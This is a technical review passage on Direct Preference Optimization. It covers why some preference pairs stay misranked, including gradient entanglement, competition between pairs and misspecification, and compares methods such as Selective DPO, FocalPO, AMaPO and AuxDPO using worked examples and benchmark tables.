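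*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) compares the log-probabilities of a fixed set of responses at successive checkpoints with their starting values. One category contains the pairs on which DPO does what people usually expect: the preferred response has become no less probable and the rejected one no more probable. Every pair in this category has a margin of at least zero, but it may still be likelihood-misranked. The example pair is in this category when the preferred response is at −112 and the rejected one at −104, even though the rejected response is still more probable.

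Training can also undo earlier progress. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a model was trained with DPO for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. Only 39.3% of the held-out helpfulness pairs had a larger margin after the second stage than before it. The decreases were concentrated among pairs with large margins, which can shrink a good deal before they change sign. This helps explain how accuracy can hold steady while the margins of many pairs shrink.

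When raters disagree, DPO makes some pairs worse from the start. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B on data with conflicting preferences and recorded margins separately for the majority's and the minority's labels. During training, the majority's margins grew, while the minority's were negative and kept falling. Every DPO margin starts at zero, so training itself made the minority's pairs reward-misranked on average. This is unavoidable when the two groups rank the same two responses in opposite order, because one group's margin is the negative of the other's.

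Pairs can also compete when their labels do not conflict. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) illustrates this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. In one dataset, 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses. Starting from equal probabilities, DPO ended at 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so the best response was the least likely. With ten comparisons of each kind, it ended at 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, which put the best response first but the other two in the wrong order.

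No value of $\theta$ orders all three pairs correctly, so which pairs the policy gets right depends on the number of comparisons of each kind. A language model is far more flexible, but its pairs also share parameters, so an update that raises one pair's margin can lower another's.

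## Why some pairs stay misranked

The flip threshold shows how far a pair must move to be ranked correctly, but not how fast it will move. Some pairs hardly move, or move in the wrong direction. Some researchers think these pairs are too difficult for the model. Others attribute the problem to parameters shared across responses and pairs, or to policies that cannot represent the correct order.

### The order in which models learn pairs

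Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure a pair's difficulty by how long the model takes to learn it. A pair's *learned step* is the earliest step after which its reward margin stays above 0.4 for the rest of the run. They compute it only on held-out pairs, so that a pair's position in the training data can't affect the result.

This measures progress in reward, not the likelihood order. At $\beta=0.01$, the value in their alignment runs, a margin of 0.4 means the log-odds of the preferred response have risen by 40. That is enough to flip the example pair, which has a reference gap of 20, but a pair with a gap of 50 would count as learned and still be misranked by likelihood. Conversely, a pair that the reference model already orders correctly can count as difficult.

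Gao and colleagues trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of UltraFeedback and tracked 300 test pairs across the 40 runs. The learned steps ranged from 1 to 948. The pairs crossed the threshold in much the same order from run to run, even though the data and random seed changed.

Finding the learned step requires an evaluation after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole dataset. *Validation loss* serves as a substitute. It is a pair's DPO loss under a model trained with DPO on the half of the data that excludes the pair. Training on each half of three random splits produces six models and three losses per pair, which are averaged. The correlation between this average and the average learned step was 0.92 to 0.93 for each of the four models studied.

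A held-out pair contributes no gradient, so its margin rises only when updates for other pairs raise it. The consistent order therefore shows that the rest of the dataset supports some pairs more than others, but not that the late pairs would be hard to learn if a model trained on them.

### Training without the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues next trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset from the company Argilla. They presented the pairs in random order, from easy to difficult, or with the difficult ones left out. Every model did better when trained on only the easier pairs. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered win rates, as judged by a reward model, by 9.4% overall. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs.

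Three other possible explanations for the drop in win rate were tested with Mistral 7B on the Argilla data. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, to test for wrong labels, did not prevent the drop. Neither did mixing randomly chosen pairs into each sorted batch, to test for forgetting, or raising and lowering the learning rate.

The label test is evidence only against the idea that *most* of the difficult pairs are mislabelled. If 30% of the labels in that group were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong, and the win rate should still fall. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues say that some of the very hardest pairs are probably mislabelled. Reversing only the labels that disagreed with a reward model's ranking raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by less than a point.

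Selective DPO ranks all pairs by validation loss, keeps the easiest ones (half of them for UltraFeedback), and trains on those from easiest to hardest.

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
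| Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |

These gains are large, but some of them may not come from the selection. Gao and colleagues took the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper but tuned the learning rate for their own method. They also acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, and the gains are smaller after length correction. The six scoring models require the equivalent of three full passes over the data before the main training begins.

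The discarded pairs also had some value. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the second score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues note that mathematical pairs are often difficult, and that the model often gave the right answer in the wrong format.

### Capacity, or something that grows with size?

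Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their main evidence comes from training Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data, ordered from easy to difficult, with ten runs per size. They fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of data used, and it peaked at 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one.

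This is a correlation across three models of one family on one dataset of about 7,000 pairs. Larger models also start out knowing more, which could explain the correlation even if smaller models have enough parameters to store the preferences. Pairs near the point where Mistral 7B's performance began to decline included long addition problems and a translation from Japanese into Filipino, and a model that can already add or translate will recognise the better answer sooner. Small models can learn difficult pairs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B corrected the order of many more pairs in later epochs, after the validation loss had started to rise.

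A comparison of two models of equal size also counts against parameter count as the explanation. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) ranked prompts by the average reward of a model's own responses, counting those with a low average as hard. They then ran DPO separately on the hardest quarter of prompts and on an equal number of easier ones. The supervised version of Tulu 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% with the hard prompts and 29.5% with the easier ones. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the rates were 34.3% and 34.8%. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so the difference must lie in their earlier training. The test used hard prompts, not hard pairs, but "capacity" here has to mean what a model can already do.

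Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, report nearly the opposite of Gao and colleagues' result. They computed reward margins with a public Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, including negative ones, and trained Tulu 3 8B on those pairs. On all four datasets, the length-controlled win rate was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10% of pairs. On three of them, it was also higher than with the full dataset.

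Their theoretical justification is that, among pairs with positive margins, those with margins near zero have the largest pair weights. That is true of the model that computed the margins, but not of the one they trained, whose margins all start at zero. The empirical result doesn't depend on this argument. It also doesn't directly contradict Selective DPO, because the comparison is between small subsets of equal size. The pairs that are hard for a well-trained outside model may also differ from those that are hard for a model trained on half of the same dataset.

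Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, use a third definition, calling a pair difficult if the AI judge gave its two responses similar scores. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on three subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 5,000 pairs. Win rate, reward accuracy and reward margin all fell as the score differences got smaller. But the model improved when they first trained it with DPO on the other pairs and then trained it to imitate the preferred responses from the difficult pairs. This is evidence against the idea that the difficult responses are beyond the model's ability. It suggests that the responses are useful for training and that the problem comes from training on the contrast between them.

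The pairs that Pang and colleagues call difficult are probably not the ones Gao and colleagues leave out. When Gao and colleagues divided their data into easy, medium and difficult pairs by validation loss, the distributions of GPT-4's score differences overlapped heavily across the three groups. Practitioners can filter on both validation loss and score difference. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a project to train small models for reading documents, removed excessively difficult pairs on Gao and colleagues' principle and separately avoided certain pairs with small score differences.

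### When two responses have similar gradients

The usual argument against pairs of similar responses is about their gradients. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the effect *gradient entanglement*. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and let $C=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, one step of gradient descent on the DPO loss for the pair produces the changes

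$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ appears in both lines. A step that raises one response's probability also tends to raise the other's if their gradients point the same way, which is how both probabilities can fall together. For the order of the pair, what matters is the difference between the two changes:

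$$\Delta s\approx C\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$$

This is never negative, so a sufficiently small step on a pair never makes that pair's order worse. But if the gradients are nearly identical, the step barely changes the order.

Suppose the text that the two responses share contributes a component of size $a$ to both gradients, and the place where the responses differ contributes components of size 1 with opposite signs. Then $g_w=(a,1)$ and $g_l=(a,-1)$.

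| Common component $a$ | Cosine similarity of the gradients | $\Delta s$ from one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | $4C$ |
| 3 | 0.80 | $4C$ |
| 10 | 0.98 | $4C$ |

Two unrelated responses with gradients as long as those in the last row would gain $202C$, about 50 times as much, so similar responses are slow to change order by comparison. They are slow because little in them differs, not because they share text. The shared text makes their gradients longer and more alike, but its contribution cancels, so $\Delta s$ is the same in every row.

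Two responses that share an opening often have a smaller reference gap, because the shared tokens have the same log-probabilities in both and cancel out. Similar gradients keep such a pair misranked only if the gap is large compared with the squared length of the gradient difference, $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$. That seems unlikely when the responses differ only in their last token. In Yuan and colleagues' simplified model, where only the last layer learns, this squared length is then $2\|h\|^2$, where $h$ is the network's internal state before that token, and it doesn't shrink when the preferred token is very improbable.

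Yuan and colleagues tested their account by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. In one version, the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". In the others, both responses continued with the same words after the label, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". The preferred response's log-probability rose in the one-word version and fell in the others, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while each shared word had similar gradients in the two responses, with cosines close to 1 for some words.

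The experiment supports the claim that shared text couples the two probabilities, but it doesn't test whether similar pairs stay misranked. With the added endings, the measured gradients also met the condition under which the formulas predict that the preferred response gains probability, but its probability fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose.

They outline two remedies. One divides each response's gradient by its length before subtracting. To first order this guarantees that the preferred response gains probability and the rejected one loses it, but the change in order becomes

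$$\Delta s\approx C\,(\|g_w\|+\|g_l\|)(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity. In the table, the gain in the last row would drop from $4C$ to about $0.4C$, while the first row would keep its $4C$. Normalising therefore separates the two probabilities but makes pairs with much shared text slower to flip relative to others. The other remedy learns a mask that keeps only the tokens that distinguish the responses, with a penalty on the number kept, and seems better suited to correcting the order.

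Later work often cites the lack of contrast as a reason for choosing dissimilar pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) observes that DPO lacks a learning signal when the preferred and rejected responses come from nearly the same distribution. This mechanism is separate from similar wording. Two texts from the same distribution can differ in every word, but the gradients cancel across the dataset if each kind of text is preferred as often as it is rejected. Pang and colleagues attribute their result to near-identical responses, but they measured the judge's score, which can be the same for two answers that share hardly any words.

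### When pairs pull against each other

The same calculation applies between pairs. Let $d_i$ be the gradient difference $g_w-g_l$ for pair $i$. A step on pair $i$ changes the log-odds of another pair $j$ by about

$$\Delta s_j\approx\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\;d_i\cdot d_j$$

One pair's effect on another can be negative, unlike its effect on itself. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* analyses a linear model, where the formula is exact because each $d_i$ is a fixed vector, the difference between the two responses' features.

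Imagine ten pairs that all contrast a plain answer with a gushing one. Nine labels favour the plain answer and one favours the gushing answer. If style is the only feature the model can use, the nine share some margin $m$ and the tenth has $-m$. Training comes to rest when the pushes balance:

$$9\,\sigma(-m)=\sigma(m),\qquad m=\log 9\approx 2.2$$

The tenth pair ends with a margin of −2.2. Its weight is 0.90 and each of the other nine has a weight of 0.10, so their combined gradient cancels its own and the margin stops changing. The model can raise that margin only by learning something specific to the tenth pair, which would leave the other margins unchanged.

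The examples that Gao and colleagues print show something like this. In the three easiest Argilla pairs, the rejected response is written in a babyish voice, full of giggles and bounces. In one of the three hardest, the *preferred* response gushes about the football World Cup in a similar voice, and the rejected one is a plain "Yes." A model of any size trained on the other pairs would learn to avoid the style and would get this pair wrong. A few examples prove little, but competition of this kind would explain why the order of learning is so stable across models, because they all train on data with the same majority. It would also explain why leaving out the hardest pairs helps, since their gradients work against what the model learns from most of the data.

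### A policy that cannot express the order

Competition becomes permanent when the policy has too few parameters to treat the pairs separately, as in the three-response example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. The true rewards there are 1, 2 and 0, the probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and training starts at $\theta=0$. Each pair calls for a different value of $\theta$:

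| Pair, better response first | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | $\theta$ that matches it | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 1 | $\beta\theta$ | $1/\beta$ | 50 |
| Second and third | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ | $-2/\beta$ | 5 |
| Second and first | 1 | $-2\beta\theta$ | $-1/(2\beta)$ | 5 |

With $\beta=1$, which reproduces the paper's figures, the 50 comparisons initially push $\theta$ up with a total force of $50\,(\sigma(1)-\tfrac12)\approx 11.6$, while the other two pairs push it down with forces of 1.9 and 2.3. $\theta$ therefore rises to 0.40, where the forces balance. This produces the reversed order and lowers the policy's average reward from 1 to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, the initial upward force is 2.3 and the downward force is 8.4, so $\theta$ falls to −0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17.

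The other explanations don't apply here. There is no reference gap to close, the responses' preference rates follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the loss is already at its minimum, so more training would change nothing. The paper proves that, in general, DPO selects the reward function closest to the true rewards among those its policy can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. These frequencies affect the result only when the policy cannot express the true rewards, as is the case here. They then determine which errors remain.

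RLHF has the same one-parameter policy but avoids the reversal if its separate reward model learns all three rewards correctly. RLHF then looks for the best available policy given those rewards. Near the reference model, its solution depends on the rewards only through the average of reward times gradient, so changes to the rewards that leave this average the same don't affect the solution.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, uses this freedom. It gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable number, $\delta$, and minimises

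$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\delta_w-\delta_l\big)+\lambda\,\Big\|\operatorname{avg}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]\Big\|^2$$

where the first term is averaged over pairs and the second over all responses in the data. The offsets can absorb the part of the reward that the policy has no way to express, and the penalty keeps them from absorbing the part it should learn. They play no role when the finished model generates text.

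In the example, the three gradients at $\theta=0$ are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint requires the first two responses to have the same offset, $t$. Set the third offset to zero. Matching the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 then takes

$$\beta\theta+t=1,\qquad -\beta\theta+t=2$$

which gives $t=1.5$ and $\beta\theta=-0.5$. At $\beta=1$ the probabilities are 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30, and the average reward is 1.20, however many comparisons there are of each pair. The order of the first and third responses is still wrong, as it must be if the second is to come first. The equivalence with RLHF is also only local, valid for large $\beta$. Solving the RLHF problem exactly at $\beta=1$ gives $\theta\approx-1.0$, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far.

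The paper measured the ranking accuracy of language models. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 pairs rose by 14% with DPO and by 32% with AuxDPO. For Qwen3 0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. These changes are relative to each model's starting accuracy, not in percentage points.

If too few parameters are the problem, AuxDPO's advantage over DPO should be largest when little of the model can change. The experiments varied the trainable share of the layers from 25% to 100%, and also included training only the last layer or a very small adapter. As predicted, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the most restricted settings. But it also did better when every parameter was trainable, where the explanation is less convincing.

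A language model has billions of parameters and trains on perhaps 60,000 pairs, and the paper notes that pairs are usually far fewer than parameters. The paper's analysis uses a linear approximation, in which a policy can give every training pair any margin as long as no pair's gradient difference is a linear combination of the others'. A fully trainable model could then rank every training pair as labeled. Misspecification more plausibly explains errors on responses outside the training data, or training pairs that stay misranked when developers train only a small adapter.

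## Whether to push harder or less on misranked pairs

Because training pairs share parameters, putting more weight on misranked pairs reduces the influence of the rest of the data. Two methods from 2025 respond in opposite ways to DPO's poor record at correcting misranked pairs. FocalPO gives these pairs less weight, on the view that effort spent on them is mostly wasted, while AMaPO (Adaptive Margin-attached Preference Optimization) gives them more, on the view that DPO doesn't push hard enough to correct them.

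### FocalPO

Focal loss, a technique from computer vision, multiplies the usual classification loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Examples that the model already gets right then count for less. Liu and colleagues wanted the reverse. They set $p=\sigma(m)$, the probability that the implicit rewards give to the label, and first multiplied the DPO loss by $(1-p)^{-\gamma}$. This often produced invalid gradients, so they switched to a different factor:

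$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FocalPO}}=-\,p^{\gamma}\log p$$

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives the pair weight

$$p^{\gamma}(1-p)(1+\gamma\log p)$$

They call the switch an approximation, but it changes how badly misranked pairs are weighted. With the first factor, the weight approaches 1 as the margin falls, as in DPO, while with the second it rises to a peak and then declines. The bell-shaped curve they use to explain the method comes entirely from this switch.

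The FocalPO paper describes its loss as giving the most weight to pairs with margins close to zero and shifting the focus to pairs the model already ranks correctly. This effect is much weaker at $\gamma = 0.05$, the value used in the main experiments. The weight there peaks near a margin of −2.2, where it is 0.71, compared with 0.90 under DPO. A misranked pair gets less weight than a pair at zero only if its margin is below about −6.9. Moving the peak to zero would take a $\gamma$ of about 0.42.

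The table shows each weight divided by its value at zero margin. The last row is a variant that Liu and colleagues tested, which is meant to emphasise misranked pairs.

| Factor on the DPO loss | $m=-4$ | $-2$ | $0$ | $2$ | $4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| $p^{\gamma}$, $\gamma=0.05$ (FocalPO) | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| $(1-p)^{\gamma}$, $\gamma=1$ | 2.45 | 2.36 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

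Under FocalPO, a pair at −2 still gets 6.0 times the weight of a pair at 2, down from 7.4 times under DPO. Correctly ranked pairs get a slightly larger share of the total weight, although their weights are no higher than in DPO.

Most pairs in these experiments probably had margins too small for the bell shape to matter. The Mistral run used $\beta=0.01$, so a margin of −2.2 would mean that the log-odds of the preferred response had fallen by 220. Near a margin of zero, FocalPO's weight curve is about 10% flatter than DPO's, so early in training FocalPO behaves much like DPO with $\beta$ lowered by 10%.

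### FocalPO's results

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses, ranked by a reward model, and a supervised Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 LC | Llama 3, raw | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 LC | Mistral, raw | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 33.1% | 20.6% | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 33.8% | 21.5% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
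| FocalPO | 54.7% | 49.8% | 34.6% | 22.5% | 20.1% | 17.1% |

FocalPO did better than DPO in every column and better than SimPO in all but one, but most of the margins are small. Deng and colleagues' figures for similar models suggest that the standard deviation of an AlpacaEval 2 win rate is roughly 1 to 1.6 points, so the lead over SimPO could be due to chance. The largest gain over DPO, 6.5 points on Llama 3, falls to 2.3 without the length correction. A gain of 6.5 points is surprising because the weights differ so little from DPO's, and it would take repeated runs to show that the change in weights caused it.

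Liu and colleagues also compared giving misranked pairs more weight with giving them less. The first variant did worse than DPO, and the second, FocalPO, did better. They conclude that training should prioritise pairs the model already ranks correctly.

The comparison is uneven because the variant departs drastically from DPO while FocalPO departs only slightly, as the table of weights shows. The variant gives a pair with a margin of −2 about 36 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2, compared with 7.4 times for DPO and 6.0 times for FocalPO. Near zero margin, the variant behaves like DPO with $\beta$ raised by 77%. The variant's poor result may show only that this change was too large, or that the variant gives pairs too little weight as soon as the model has begun to learn them.

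Using $\gamma=1$ for both would not have been a fair test either, because FocalPO's weight turns negative when $\log p<-1/\gamma$, and the loss then pushes the pair further in the wrong direction. At $\gamma=0.05$ this happens only below a margin of −20, but at $\gamma=1$ it would happen below −0.54. The natural counterpart to FocalPO is $(1-p)^{0.05}$, with $\beta$ and the learning rate tuned separately for each loss.

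### AMaPO

Deng and colleagues treat each loss as setting a target that the pair's score has to exceed before the gradient fades. In DPO, the reference model sets this target at $-\beta c$. For the example pair with $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the target is −2, so the gradient fades while the rejected response is still more probable. They call this underfitting. When the reference model already strongly favors the chosen response, the target is high and DPO keeps pushing on a pair that needs no correction, which they call overfitting. SimPO's target is a positive constant, which avoids underfitting, but it applies to correctly ranked pairs as well.

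AMaPO keeps SimPO's score, the scaled difference in average log-probability per token, and replaces the constant target with one that depends on the pair:

$$r=\beta\,(a_w-a_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{AMaPO}}=-\log\sigma(r-h)$$

To find $h$, the method first computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of the scores in the current batch. It then sets

$$g=\max\!\Big(\frac{\mu-r}{\sigma_r}\,\mu,\;0\Big),\qquad h=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g=0\\ \beta e^{g} & \text{if } g>0\end{cases}$$

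No gradient flows through $h$, so the pair weight is $\sigma(h-r)$.

Deng and colleagues describe this as a large margin for misranked pairs and none for correctly ranked ones. In the formula, however, the dividing line is the batch mean and not zero. Suppose the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, and $\beta=3$, the value for the Llama models. The pair weights are then:

| Score $r$ | No target | SimPO, target 1 | AMaPO |
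|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

AMaPO gives pairs below the batch mean a weight close to 1 and gives pairs above it the weight they would have with no target. The pair at 0.9 is correctly ranked, yet its weight more than triples. The badly misranked pair at −2 gains little because its weight was already near the maximum of 1. The exponential makes $h$ very large for such a pair (about 60 here), but it can't raise the weight past that maximum.

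The formula also reverses if the batch mean is negative, because the factor $\mu$ changes the sign. Pairs above the mean then get the extra target and pairs below it get none. This could happen early in training, since length-normalised ranking accuracy often starts only slightly above 50%.

### AMaPO's win rates and ablation

Deng and colleagues tested AMaPO on the four starting models described earlier. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the raw win rate.

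| Method | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% / 15.5% | 40.3% / 37.9% | 15.1% / 12.5% | 26.8% / 24.9% |
| SimPO | 22.0% / 20.3% | 44.7% / 40.5% | 21.5% / 20.8% | 32.1% / 34.8% |
| AMaPO | 26.4% / 21.4% | 46.1% / 41.3% | 24.3% / 20.6% | 34.5% / 35.1% |

AMaPO clearly beats DPO, but the two differ in several ways. SimPO uses the same score as AMaPO, so it is the better baseline for judging the adaptive target. AMaPO's length-controlled win rates are 1.4 to 4.4 points higher than SimPO's, but the raw win rates differ by at most 1.1 points, and SimPO is slightly ahead on Mistral Base. On Llama Base, where the length-controlled gain is largest, AMaPO's answers were about 11% shorter. Much of AMaPO's advantage over SimPO therefore comes from shorter answers of similar quality.

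Deng and colleagues say they tuned every baseline thoroughly. Their search covered 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 16 for AMaPO. But their DPO scores for the two Base models exactly match those in Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper, so they may have copied at least some baseline scores from it.

If AMaPO corrected more misranked pairs, accuracy on the training prompts should rise. AMaPO's accuracy on these prompts was higher than SimPO's by 1.2 points on Mistral Base and 1.5 on Mistral Instruct, but lower by 0.8 on Llama Base and 0.4 on Llama Instruct. Accuracy rose most on responses from models outside the training set, from 76.1% to 83.6% for Mistral Base.

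An ablation on the two Llama models removed parts of the method:

| Version | Base, LC | Base, raw | Instruct, LC | Instruct, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AMaPO | 26.4% | 21.4% | 46.1% | 41.3% |
| Without Z-normalisation | 24.8% | 20.4% | 44.2% | 39.6% |
| Without the exponential | 24.0% | 17.6% | 47.1% | 42.9% |
| Without either | 20.7% | 16.4% | 47.2% | 42.5% |
| Without the zero target for correct pairs | 22.3% | 21.1% | 48.6% | 45.0% |

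Deng and colleagues write that "removing any single component results in a notable performance degradation". That holds for the Base model, but on the Instruct model, three of the four ablations raised both win rates. The best version omitted the zero target, which is meant to prevent wasted training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Its raw win rate was 3.7 points higher than the full method's. For the Instruct model, the claim holds only on MT-Bench, another benchmark with an AI judge, where the score fell from 7.2 to between 6.7 and 7.0.

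A test of batch size also suggests that pushing too hard on misranked pairs can hurt. Increasing the number of pairs used to estimate the mean from 16 to 64 raised Llama Base's accuracy on the hard RM-Bench pairs from 24.5% to 25.8% but lowered its length-controlled win rate from 27.9% to 22.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to amplifying the gradients of hard pairs too much, which makes the model's distribution too sharp.

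### Do the two methods conflict?

FocalPO and AMaPO define "misranked" differently. In the earlier pair, the preferred response's lead in log-probability fell from 20 to 8. The pair's DPO margin is −1.2, so FocalPO counts it as misranked and lowers its weight from 0.77 to 0.66. If both responses have 50 tokens, the pair's AMaPO score is $3\times 8/50=0.48$, so AMaPO counts it as correctly ranked.

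They also differ at the first step, when FocalPO gives every pair the same weight of 0.47, while AMaPO already distinguishes between pairs.

FocalPO and AMaPO differ less in how they weight misranked pairs than their descriptions suggest. Under DPO, a pair at −2 has 1.76 times the weight of a pair at zero. The ratio is 1.52 for FocalPO and, in the example batch, 1.00 for AMaPO, so both reduce the difference in weight between badly misranked pairs and borderline ones. They differ more clearly on pairs that are already ranked correctly, since AMaPO cuts their share of the gradient and FocalPO slightly raises it.

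The ablation is the most direct evidence on that disagreement, and its results are mixed. Giving correct pairs a positive target lowered the Base model's length-controlled win rate and raised the Instruct model's. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, AMaPO scored below SimPO with all four starting models. Deng and colleagues suggest that continued pressure on correctly ranked pairs may help a model write mathematical solutions.

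The published scores don't show which method is better. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the two teams used different reward models to rank the training responses. DPO scored 48.2% in one paper and 40.3% in the other, a difference larger than either method's gain over DPO on that model. Deng and colleagues did not include FocalPO in their experiments. They discuss it in an appendix but reach no definite conclusion about it from their analysis.

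### Training only on the lowest margins

Selecting data is an extreme form of weighting that gives some pairs no weight. Selective DPO drops the pairs with the highest held-out loss, whereas Qi and colleagues keep the 10% with the smallest implicit reward gaps under another model.

Qi and colleagues present the selected pairs as boundary cases, where the model is unsure which response is better, and they call negative gaps undesirable. But their selection rule ranks pairs by signed gap, not by distance from zero, so the pairs that the selecting model gets most wrong come first. If that model misranks at least a tenth of the dataset, every selected pair has a negative gap. They do not report the share, but a model could easily misrank a tenth of a preference dataset, given how often people disagree about which response is better. The method may therefore train mostly or only on reward-misranked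 pairs, including many with wrong labels.

Besides the DPO results described earlier, the paper reports results for reward models trained on the selected pairs. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled comparisons, training on the selected 10% gave higher accuracy than training on a random 10% for all four datasets. For Skywork, a dataset of 77,000 pairs, the scores were 75.9% and 71.9%. Training on the full dataset gave even higher accuracy for three of the four, including Skywork, where it reached 78.1%.

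Length explains part of the gain. Summed reward gaps tend to be larger for long responses, and the selected responses were longer than average. Picking the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave 73.0%, about a quarter of the way from the random subset's result to the selected subset's.

Pairs with the most negative gaps may also do harm. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest gaps gave 62.8% accuracy, while training on the lowest 10% gave 70.6%. Too little data probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and around 6,000 selected pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 73.3%. The next 5% of pairs, whose gaps are less extreme, apparently made up for problems with the first 5%. A random 5% of SHP would have been a useful control.

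The DPO experiments also show that comparing a selected subset only with the full dataset can overstate the benefit of selection. On Skywork, the length-controlled win rate was 18.1% with all the data, 19.6% with a random 10%, and 20.6% with the selected subset. More of the selected subset's gain over the full dataset therefore came from using fewer pairs than from choosing them well.

### Weighting by the size of the preference

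In FocalPO and AMaPO, how hard the loss pushes on a pair depends on the model's current scores, but not on how much better the preferred response is. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how this can misdirect training in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. They train neural networks to solve routing and packing problems, where a program can calculate the exact value of every solution. Their loss is the logistic loss without a reference model, and its scale, which corresponds to $\beta$, is 0.05.

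In their example, the preferred solution in one pair is better by 10 points, and the model gives it a log-probability 0.01 higher than the rejected solution's. In a second pair, the preferred solution is better by only 0.01 points, and its log-probability is 50 lower. The first pair gets a weight of 0.50 and the second gets 0.92, although the difference in quality is a thousand times smaller in the second pair.

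Zhang and colleagues warn that misranked near-ties can dominate the gradient. With the logistic loss, one such pair can have at most twice the weight of a pair with a margin of zero. The risk is greater when there are many near-ties, or late in training, when the important pairs have already lost most of their weight.

Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by

$$1+\lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{\bar\Delta}$$

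where $\Delta$ is the pair's difference in reward and $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in the batch. If the two example pairs form a batch and $\lambda=1$, the factors are about 3 and 1, and the weights become 1.5 and 0.93. The important pair now counts for more.

The loss they actually use also adds the opposite label to every pair, with a weight of 1. Each pair then has a finite optimum, where the model's probability for the better solution is

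$$\frac{1+\lambda\Delta/\bar\Delta}{2+\lambda\Delta/\bar\Delta}$$

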